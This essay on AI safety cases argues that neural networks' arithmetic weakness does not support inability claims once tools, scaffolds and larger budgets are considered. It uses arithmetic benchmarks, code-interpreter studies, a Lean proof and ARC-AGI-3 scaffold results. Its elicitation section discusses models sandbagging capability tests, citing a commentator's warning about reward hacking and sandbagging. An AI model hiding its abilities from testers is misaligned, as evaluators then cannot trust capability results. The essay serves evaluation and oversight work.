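Early in 2026 there was still good evidence that leading models were unreliable at long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Without a code tool, all of them got clearly worse as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one, the model shifted a number sideways, as if it had lined up the columns wrongly. In the other, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

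GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end, which seems to disrupt the alignment of the digits. A tester could easily find or miss this weakness depending on the length they choose. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (April 2026) reported a steep decline for multiplication too, with accuracy close to zero on the most demanding problems. It presented the same problems as text, images and audio, and the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came from the calculation.

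By the autumn the best models were doing much better. On 31 October, Mohsenvand gave ten other language models the same 220 problems as Sketchpad, with 20 for each length of number. The leading models ran with reasoning set to high and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. Mohsenvand mentions no tools in describing the set-up. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every multiplication right, up to 20 digits in each number. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for six of the models.

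| Model | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

It isn't clear how much of the improvement since Bie and colleagues' work comes from newer models and how much from letting them write out their working. The distinction hardly matters for a safety case, since an attacker would use the newer model and let it write out its working.

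The failures in the table also differ in kind. On the 20-digit products, gpt-oss-120b ran out of tokens in all 17 of its failures, while Gemma 4 31B never ran out but gave wrong answers. A larger token budget might help the first model but would probably do little for the second. Gemini also ran out of tokens in most of its failures. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every time, and their few wrong answers looked just like their right ones. Such errors are a problem for anyone who relies on these models for accounts, but they are poor evidence that the models can't do long arithmetic.

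Tests like these can't prove that a model is exact either. Mohsenvand shows that when each step can draw on all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought, one can construct, for any finite set of tests, a network that passes them all and still fails on some longer problem. Sketchpad is an exception only because each step uses just its three cells. The result is a warning for people who need a model to be right every time, but it doesn't support an inability argument, which requires the model to be wrong practically every time.

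### How small errors add up

In a long multiplication, as in any task with many steps, even a small error rate compounds. Suppose a model gets each product of two digits right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and the additions never go wrong. By the school method, multiplying two 10-digit numbers takes 10 × 10 = 100 of these products, and two 50-digit numbers take 2,500. The chance of a completely correct answer is then

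- 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 for 10-digit numbers
- 0.999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08 for 50-digit numbers.

The same model looks reliable at one length and hopeless at the other, though its underlying skill is the same. The success rate is also very sensitive to the error rate. At 99.99% accuracy per product, the 50-digit multiplication would succeed about 78% of the time.

The convenient assumption that errors are independent has some support. Bie and colleagues compared models' mistakes with what independent errors would produce, using additions with exactly 15 columns where a carry was a close call. The match was close for several models, though they tended to do better than predicted at the last of these columns. The assumption doesn't suit mistakes in aligning the digits, because a single one can make most of the answer wrong.

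The figure of 99.9% accuracy per step now looks too low for the best models. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, so a model with that accuracy would get about 67% of such multiplications right, and its chance of getting all 20 of Mohsenvand's right would be about one in 3,000. Four models in the table got all 20 right. Either they make fewer errors per step, use a better method, or correct some of their mistakes along the way.

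Even the 8% success rate per attempt gives a safety case little support if the attacker can tell when an answer is right. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 57% after 10 tries and 90% after 27.

Checking during the calculation improves accuracy far more than starting again. If the model works out every digit product twice and redoes it whenever the two results differ, a mistake goes undetected only when the model makes the same one twice. That happens at most about once in a million products. The 50-digit multiplication then succeeds more than 99% of the time, for roughly double the work. The model can do all of this in its chain of thought, without a tool.

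Other checks take less computation. An old bookkeeping method compares remainders on division by 9, which are easy to find by adding up a number's digits. The digits of 4,817 add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 2, and so do those of 3,926. Their product should therefore leave 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of the answer, 18,911,542, add up to 31, which does leave 4. If the model had got one digit wrong by one, the check would have caught it. The check misses about one in nine random errors, so a model could use it to reject most wrong answers before doing anything that takes more computation.

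All of this depends on the model not making the same mistake every time. If it has learned a wrong rule, or always misaligns numbers of a certain length, its attempts will agree and still be wrong. GPT-5's trouble with lengths that aren't multiples of three suggests that some errors are like this. A reviewer can ask the developer to run each failed problem several more times. Wrong answers that vary from run to run suggest slips, which checking and retrying should mostly remove. The same wrong answer each time would be better evidence of a gap in what the model has learned, although Bai and colleagues' experiment suggests that further training might close even that gap.

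Very long calculations remain out of reach for a model working on its own. If it has to do a million single-digit products, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰, and starting over won't help. If the model did each product twice and tried again whenever the results disagreed, the chance would rise to about 37%. Requiring three matching results would raise it above 99%. But even at ten tokens per product, doing each product three times would take 30 million tokens, about 900 times what Mohsenvand allowed. The obstacle is then the amount of text the model has to write, which a model that can run code avoids.

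## Checking what code execution and other tools add

A model that can run Python can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers with one line of code. If the numbers are already in a file, it doesn't have to copy them. So the third step of the inability argument, that nothing else in the system supplies exact computation, is false for a model with an interpreter. The developer can then only claim that the model uses the interpreter badly. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from mathematics, where researchers have tested the same models with and without code.

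### Choosing a calculation and carrying it out

When a computer does the calculation, the model only has to choose the right calculation and write it as a program. Its chance of making a mistake depends on the length of the program, not on how many steps the computer performs. If a model gets each line of code right 99.9% of the time, a three-line loop is correct about 99.7% of the time, whether it repeats ten times or ten million.

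In late 2022, researchers began having models write their reasoning as a program, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. Two methods that did this were program-aided language models and Program of Thoughts. Toolformer, from researchers at Meta in 2023, learned when to call a tool and which one to call. Since then, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models to use tools. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

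Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, describe one such method, ReTool. The model first learns to imitate worked solutions that include code. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a real interpreter, where it receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no bonus for using the tool. They applied ReTool to a coding model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American contest for strong high-school students. The score rose from 7.1% to 15.8% after the imitation stage and to 40.0% after reinforcement learning. A safety case that relies on a model using tools poorly therefore has to allow for somebody training it further.

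### What Lin and Xu proved

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. They compare a language model that only writes text with the same model connected to a tool that always gives the same output for the same input, such as a Python interpreter. A trajectory is everything that appears on the way to an answer, including any tool calls and their results. The support of a model, for a given problem x, is the set of trajectories that it has any chance at all of producing. That is very generous, because language models give a tiny probability to almost any text, so Lin and Xu also set a threshold ε and keep only the trajectories that reach it:

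supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε},

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces trajectory y in response to x. They call this the empirical support. Their first theorem is that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only model is a strict subset of that of the model with the tool. In other words, the tool adds trajectories and takes none away.

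The proof uses a random oracle, an idealised hash function that assigns a random string of m bits to every new input and returns the same string whenever that input comes up again. The model with the tool can look the string up, but the text-only model has to guess it. For a trajectory y* that contains the string,

q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where q is the text-only model's probability and p is that of the model with the tool. If the string has 256 bits, the last factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Any threshold between the two probabilities includes y* for one model and excludes it for the other.

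This theorem has less to do with calculation than it seems. The tool supplies a string that the text-only model cannot work out, whereas a real hash function is a published procedure that a model could in principle follow by hand. The theorem also assumes that a model can ignore its tool and perform exactly as before, which isn't always true. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, was offered Python on BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems, its accuracy fell from 66% to 58%, even though it made almost no tool calls. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should therefore run it with and without the tool and keep the better result.

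Lin and Xu's second theorem is more relevant to exact computation. They count two trajectories as the same strategy if both solve the problem with the same algorithm. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a token budget if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget, which covers the prompt, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tool. They prove that, for any budget, large enough problems have strategies that are in the feasible support only with the tool.

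A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write, and one that checks up to ten billion takes hardly any more. If the model writes out its working instead, the text gets longer with each number, so it eventually exceeds any token limit while the program still fits. This depends on the program staying short as the problem grows, which is true of loops and searches but not of tasks where the model has to type in a huge amount of data itself.

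The theorem also depends on ignoring the computer's running time, because the budget counts only tokens. A program that tries every possible 128-bit key is a few lines long, so it falls within the feasible support of any competent coding model, but at a trillion keys a second it would take about 10¹⁹ years to finish. A strategy also counts as feasible if the model has any chance above zero of producing it, however small. So the theorem rules out the general inference from "the network can't do this in text" to "the system can't do this", but it can't establish that the system could carry out any particular dangerous task in practice.

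### Many attempts, with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested their theory with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train a version that could run Python, and compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The problems came from two years of AIME and from Omni-MATH-512, a selection of 512 very difficult competition problems.

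| Problems | Attempts | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

On Omni-MATH-512, eight attempts with Python solved slightly more problems than 256 attempts without it. With 256 attempts each, the version with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only version did not, and missed about nine that the text-only version solved. The AIME results are weaker evidence because each test has only 30 problems, and the gap on AIME 2025 after 256 attempts is three problems.

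The comparison is also flawed because the version with Python had been through extra training and the text-only model apparently had not, so some of the gain could come from the training. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) help to separate the effects of training and code. They took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with no training in tool use and changed only the prompt, so that it either reasoned in text or could run code. Code raised pass@k on all four of their problem sets. With enough attempts, this untrained model overtook the version they had trained to use code. Training seems to have made success more likely on any one attempt, while the interpreter extended the range of problems the model could solve at all.

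Python also helped on problems that are not mostly calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. Python helped most on the most algorithmic problems, but even on the least algorithmic ones, it raised the share solved within 256 attempts by about 9 percentage points.

One of their examples suggests why. The problem asks how many pairs of m and n, each up to 100, allow a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another to fit exactly inside a certain circle. The model reduced the geometry to a single equation with no neat solution, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. A person would probably have looked for a pattern, because testing every pair by hand would take too long. A reviewer who looks for exact computation only in tasks that resemble arithmetic will miss cases like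 this, where a model turns a different kind of problem into a search.

### The same program, run by Python or by the model

Code might help simply because writing a program makes a model reason more clearly. To test this, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, ranging from arithmetic to route planning. In one condition, the models reasoned in words. In another, they wrote a Python program and then worked out its output themselves. In the third, Python ran the same program.

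The models got 17.2% right in words, 17.4% when they simulated their own programs, and 48.8% when Python ran them. Writing in code made almost no difference on its own. In 33.1% of cases, Python got the right answer from a program that the model had simulated wrongly, and the reverse happened in only 1.6%. This supports the first step of the inability argument, that models are poor at carrying out exact procedures, at least for these models. It also shows that this weakness offers little protection once an interpreter is available.

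Some of the tasks may be faulty. All three conditions scored zero on 68 problems such as sorting and scheduling, although Python can sort a list with one command. A mismatch in answer format seems a more likely cause than a failure to sort, and if that is the cause, 48.8% is too low. The six models were also fairly small or old. Tong and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5.4, which got 42.6% of 350 problems right working in words and 54.0% of 324 with code execution. If the 26 missing problems all count as failures, the second figure is still 50%. Their results for Claude Opus 4.6 are hard to interpret because they cover 330 problems in one condition and only 138 in the other.

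*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) found a larger gap in November. Liu and Ran wrote word problems that combine several additions, subtractions and multiplications, so they could vary the length of the numbers and the number of operations separately. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, one with solutions in words, one with solutions in Python and one with solutions in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, the copy that reasoned in words got 38.4% right and the copy that wrote Python got 95.0%. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy in words fell from 69% to 11%, while accuracy with Python never fell below 86%.

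However, the models that reasoned in words had little room to do so. Liu and Ran allowed only 256 tokens for a written solution in their main experiment, and they switched off the larger models' usual long internal reasoning when they tested them. With 32,768 tokens, the best models Mohsenvand tested could multiply 20-digit numbers perfectly without a tool. The gap between code and written reasoning thus depends heavily on how much a model may write. A developer might find that code adds nothing to a strong reasoning model on short sums, but by Lin and Xu's second theorem the gap should return once the calculations are long enough.

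Taking tools away can distort a test too. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on solutions that used Python, its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, the model kept writing programs and making up their output, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. Including some solutions without code in the training data brought accuracy back up to 49.0%. Bai, Min and colleagues also saw a large drop when they stopped their trained model from running code. Developers now routinely train models to use tools, so a poor score without them may partly reflect reliance on tools rather than a limit of the network.

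### What benchmarks with tools measure

Liu and Ran's word problems measure close to the minimum of tool use. The model has to read a short story, pick out the numbers and combine them in the right order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open model from China, solved 97.9% of the full set of 2,000 problems when it wrote programs in Lean and about 89% when it reasoned in words. Qwen3.5-27B solved 97.1% with programs and about 71% in words. Neither model was specially trained for the test, and each was given only one worked example.

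Contest mathematics requires more, because the model has to find a method before it can program it. Cheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, TRICE-30B, to mix reasoning with short pieces of Python, then tested it with and without the interpreter. Their hardest test, APEX 2025, consists of Olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero.

| Test | TRICE-30B, text only | TRICE-30B, with Python |
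|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% |

On BeyondAIME, TRICE-30B with Python also beat a text-only Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which scored 71.8%. A safety case that relies on a model being too small to be harmful should account for this result. Cheng and colleagues sorted the solved problems by what the code was for, and found that the model used code more often to explore, by working through small cases or searching possibilities, than to do precise arithmetic.

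Payoungkhamdee and colleagues used SymBench, which covers a wider range of puzzles, including logic, spatial reasoning, ordering and optimisation. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5% on it with a code interpreter.

A high score on tests like these undermines the claim that a model uses its interpreter badly, but it doesn't show that the model could do anything dangerous. Each problem has one correct answer and includes all the information the solver needs. Nobody is defending the system, and the solver doesn't have to discover which computer to look at or what software it runs. A developer has to test directly whether tools help with that kind of work, as Google's security researchers did in their Naptime experiment, which gave models tools for finding software flaws.

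A low score on hard mathematics is also weak evidence of safety. TRICE-30B fails most of APEX 2025 because Olympiad problems require unusual mathematical ideas, and many harmful tasks don't require any. A developer who cites such a score in a safety case needs to explain why the harmful task would be at least as hard for the same reasons.

### Proof checkers

An interpreter runs a program exactly as written, even if the program is wrong. A proof checker, by contrast, is a program that accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The model can guess and make mistakes while looking for a proof, but a faulty proof doesn't pass.

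The most striking example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean source code and no conventional paper.

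Even if a model made a mistake in only one line in a million, its chance of writing a 17-million-line proof without an error would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, the first draft doesn't have to be right, because the checker identifies the line that fails, and the model or a person can repair it and try again. A model doing long multiplication also relies on checking when it works out each product twice, but the check on the proof is far stricter.

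The checker can't establish that the theorem in the file is the one people care about, because it would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, dealt with this problem. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, including two whose designs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The communities certified the proof as correct one day after its release.

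The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions of its logic. A second checker, written independently by other programmers, found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results. Rubinstein used an AI coding tool to run these checks, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs and anyone can repeat the process.

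The proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that unreliable components can't produce long, exact results. If a task has a check that detects each mistake, a network's error rate affects how long the work takes and how much it costs, but has much less effect on whether it gets finished. Formal mathematics has an unusually good check. Some harmful tasks have a cruder one, such as a login that either works or doesn't. Others, such as a plan that somebody can carry out only once, have nothing comparable.

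### Where tools stop helping

When code execution fails, the most common reason is that the program runs but gives the wrong answer. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, 70% of the failures were wrong answers, about 9% were syntax errors, and the rest were crashes or programs that ran out of time. Bai, Min and colleagues found that in 36% of their model's incorrect solutions, all the code had run without an error. Crashes didn't always lead to a wrong answer, since 39% of the correct solutions also included code that had failed. After a crash, the model can see from the error message that something is wrong, but it gets no such warning when a program returns a plausible wrong number.

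In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Thinking was counting arrangements and got 2,420 ÷ 32 = 75.625, which can't be right because the number of arrangements must be whole. It then wrote a program to check the result, but the program used the same mistaken assumptions and rounded the division down. The program returned 75, and the model gave that as its answer. TRICE-30B found the correct answer, 88, by running code at each stage of its reasoning, not just at the end.

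A model can also trust a tool's result too readily. Bai, Min and colleagues noticed that once code ran, their model tended to accept its output without checking it further. Some prompts are meant to prevent this. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) includes one that says the model can "choose to believe or not believe" the result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) includes another that instructs the model to compare the result with anything it can work out independently. As with slips in arithmetic, an attacker who can test the answer can ask again if it is wrong.

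Tools also add little when the difficulty lies in setting up the problem. In Bai, Min and colleagues' tests, code improved results substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but hardly at all in geometry, where the model often misunderstood the figure from the start, an error that exact calculation can't correct. If a developer can show that a dangerous task is difficult in this way, the safety argument may hold even though the system can compute exactly, but it then depends on the system's weak judgment or knowledge.

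Some calculations are too long for any computer, such as searching through every 128-bit key. But a problem can be intractable in general and still easy at the size that matters. Tong and colleagues included 360 NP-hard problems, which have no known method that stays fast as the problems grow. The models solved 69.7% of them with Python, compared with 16.8% when they simulated the same programs, because the examples were small. A safety case that relies on a calculation being too long should therefore give the calculation's actual size and the speed of the best known method. This argument would rest on a limit of computers in general, so it would be just as strong if neural networks were perfect at arithmetic.

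Finally, some models are too weak to benefit much. On SymBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.3% with a code interpreter, far below the 66.5% of Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size. In Liu and Ran's experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote programs that nearly always ran, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% with two operations to 44.0% with four, mostly because the programs calculated the wrong thing. For a model like this, a developer could reasonably claim that an interpreter doesn't make up for the network's weaknesses. The developer would need to support that claim with tests in which the model had the interpreter and had been through training like ReTool.

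## Choosing the tools, scaffold and budget for a capability test

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. An inability argument has to rule out the second explanation. Evaluators call bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and say that a test with too little of it "underelicits" the model. Testers who accept the premise that neural networks are bad at exact computation are especially likely to underelicit.

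### How much effort is enough

In the template by Goemans and colleagues, underelicitation happens either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging. How hard the testers have to try depends on the attacker in the risk model. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. If the attacker is sophisticated, under the template testers should use the best methods known, which usually means well-chosen prompts, tools such as a web browser, an agent scaffold, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

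After choosing the tools, scaffold and budget, testers improve them in rounds. They run the model on practice tasks, look for failures with a trivial cause, such as a crashed tool or a misread instruction, fix the cause and run the model again. They stop when no such failures remain, more work brings little improvement and, ideally, nobody knows of a method that would predictably bring a large gain.

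Under a similar rule in the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, testers should at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage. This is demanding because misusers don't have to write their own software. A data analyst with no hacking experience can download a scaffold that experts wrote. Limited effort is therefore enough only if the test includes the best scaffold that such a person could easily get.

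In a human uplift experiment, people with roughly the attacker's skills try to complete the tasks with the model's help in a chat window. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, sometimes with hints from a tester. Goemans and colleagues want developers to consider both, since an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would using a chat window.

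### One model in two scaffolds

The clearest recent evidence of how much a scaffold can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read its attempts and saw it spend a long time on each move but make little progress. Much of the trouble came from the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. As a result, the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI built a scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages.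 On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now reports results from two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, the provider adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also breaks the scores down by how much reasoning the model was set to do.

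| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a tester had only the standard scaffold and kept raising the reasoning setting. Going from high to extra high would have added 4.5 points, and going to maximum another 3.4. The gains would have seemed to be shrinking, and the tester might reasonably have stopped at 62.7%. Changing how the model's memory worked would have added another 36 points. Shrinking gains are therefore good evidence of a model's limit only if the testers have varied every part of the set-up, including parts that seem to be routine implementation details.

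A large budget doesn't show that they have done so. The standard run at maximum reasoning cost about $26,000, while the adapter run with reasoning switched off cost about $23,500 and scored far higher. (ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, so small differences in cost may not mean much.)

For a safety case, people deciding whether a system could break into a power company don't need to know whether its abilities come from the model or the scaffold. Constantin's title credits the scaffold, or harness, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to rank models. ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffold for that purpose because it treats every company's model alike. But OpenAI points out that it uses the same two memory settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, so an ordinary customer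 may have had a better scaffold than the official test.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code, and it built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, predicting patrols and checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns that these results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools, so they are hard to compare with the results of people who had no tools. But combined performance is the right thing to measure for an inability argument.

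People outside the big companies can find good scaffolds too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. The model's official score is 30.16%, but the two scores may come from different sets of games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-source Qwen model that scored 75.56 on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It ran on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access or any training on the test games. The agent tested its ideas about each game with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts.

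Frieder found that the result came from many choices working together, not from any single component. Testers who try improvements one at a time, and drop any that don't help alone, could easily miss such a combination. They also can't match the number of people who may be looking for one. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in the two ARC competitions of 2026. The best score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, which uses static puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, though better models presumably account for some of the gain.

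These are games with fixed rules, so the size of the gains may not carry over to hacking. But the cause of the original failure might also affect hacking, because breaking into a network takes many steps, and an agent that forgets what it has learned about the network will do badly.

### Tokens, money and repeated attempts

An agent spends tokens whenever it writes a program, reads the result or tries something else, so a cap on tokens limits how long it can keep trying. AISI tests models on a suite of self-contained security tasks and allows 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that this cap and a simple scaffold make results comparable over time but understate what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved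 the sixth on every attempt.

In its cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and still thought a larger budget would probably improve performance, especially for recent models. It plots the average number of steps each model completes in a 32-step simulated attack against the tokens spent. A reviewer could ask a developer for the same kind of graph. If the line is still rising where the testers stopped, the model may have failed only because its budget ran out. Counting steps also shows how close the model came to finishing, which a pass or fail result doesn't show.

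It helps to translate the budget into money. The attacker in the worked example by Goemans and colleagues has $1,000 to spend. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million, a round figure chosen for the example. An attempt of 2.5 million tokens then costs $12.50, and the attacker can afford 80 of them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success is

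1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. The test would then seem to support an inability argument, even though an attacker who made many more attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Ruling this out by repetition takes many attempts. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 10%, each attempt must have less than about a 0.13% chance. To be 95% confident of that from failures alone, testers would need about 2,300 consecutive failures, which would cost roughly $28,000 for one task. A large AI company could afford this. But testers must spend about 28 times as much as the attacker, whatever the attacker's budget, so the method is impractical against a state with millions of dollars to spend. Against such an attacker, the developer needs evidence that the model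 isn't close to succeeding, such as an early step that it never gets past even with a much larger budget.

### Hidden improvements and sandbagging

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a better prompt or more tokens would leave hidden. It is also the template's main defence against sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model couldn't keep hiding an ability through this training unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly, and that developers can check for such a jump by comparing performance across models of the same family. Sandbagging now comes up in product reviews too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, tells users of GPT-6.2 Astra to worry about "various forms of reward hacking and sandbagging", although this is a commentator's impression rather than a controlled test result.

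Fine-tuning can also fail, which the template lists as a defeater. The model may not generalise from the examples, or the examples may show a method that doesn't suit it when it could have succeeded with one the testers didn't think of. In an extreme case, the multiplication experiment by Bai, Pres and colleagues, success depended entirely on the kind of training. A developer who reports that fine-tuning didn't help should therefore say which kinds of training the testers tried.

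Another defeater is that some improvements are secret, because criminals and states have no reason to publish what works. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep up with public improvements by watching leaderboards for AI agents, code repositories and new research papers. To allow for secret ones, the template sets the threshold for an acceptable score low enough that a moderate improvement in the real world wouldn't make the system dangerous.

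The ARC-AGI-3 results give a rough idea of how far below the danger level a developer might need to set the test threshold. With a better scaffold, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose by a factor of 1.4, Gemini 4 Argon's doubled, and GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly tripled. Suppose experts judge that a system would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If an attacker's improvements could triple the score, the developer would have to set the threshold at 20%. A model that scored 55% in the developer's own test would be far from safe enough, even though it was below the danger level. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says more generally that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

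The danger level is uncertain. Ideally, testers find it by giving the same tasks to people at different skill levels, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Adding up scores can also mislead, because a system that is mediocre at both finding and exploiting flaws might be more useful to an attacker than testers would expect from either score.

Goemans and colleagues want testers to document their elicitation and give an independent reviewer the report and transcripts of individual runs. They also count it as indirect evidence if the testers followed outside guidelines, such as those from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, or if the company passed an audit of its management processes. The transcripts are probably more useful than either. By reading them, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning disappeared after every move in the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold. A company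 could follow its procedures and pass an audit without anyone noticing such a fault.

OpenAI had a good reason to investigate the low score, because it made the model seem worse than it was. When a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer has an incentive not to investigate, since the low score helps it release the model. The same fault could go unnoticed because nobody at the company finds the score puzzling. An outside reviewer should examine a surprisingly low score at least as closely as a high one, and check whether the model does much better at similar but harmless work, such as fixing ordinary software bugs.

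The report should also identify the exact version of the model. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview under the same name, and the newer one got noticeably further in AISI's cyber ranges.

### How long a failure remains good evidence

Even a well-run test becomes less informative as models and scaffolds improve. AISI's cyber time horizon is one way to estimate how fast this happens. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and relies on expert estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

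In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If the trend holds, the time until models reach some longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

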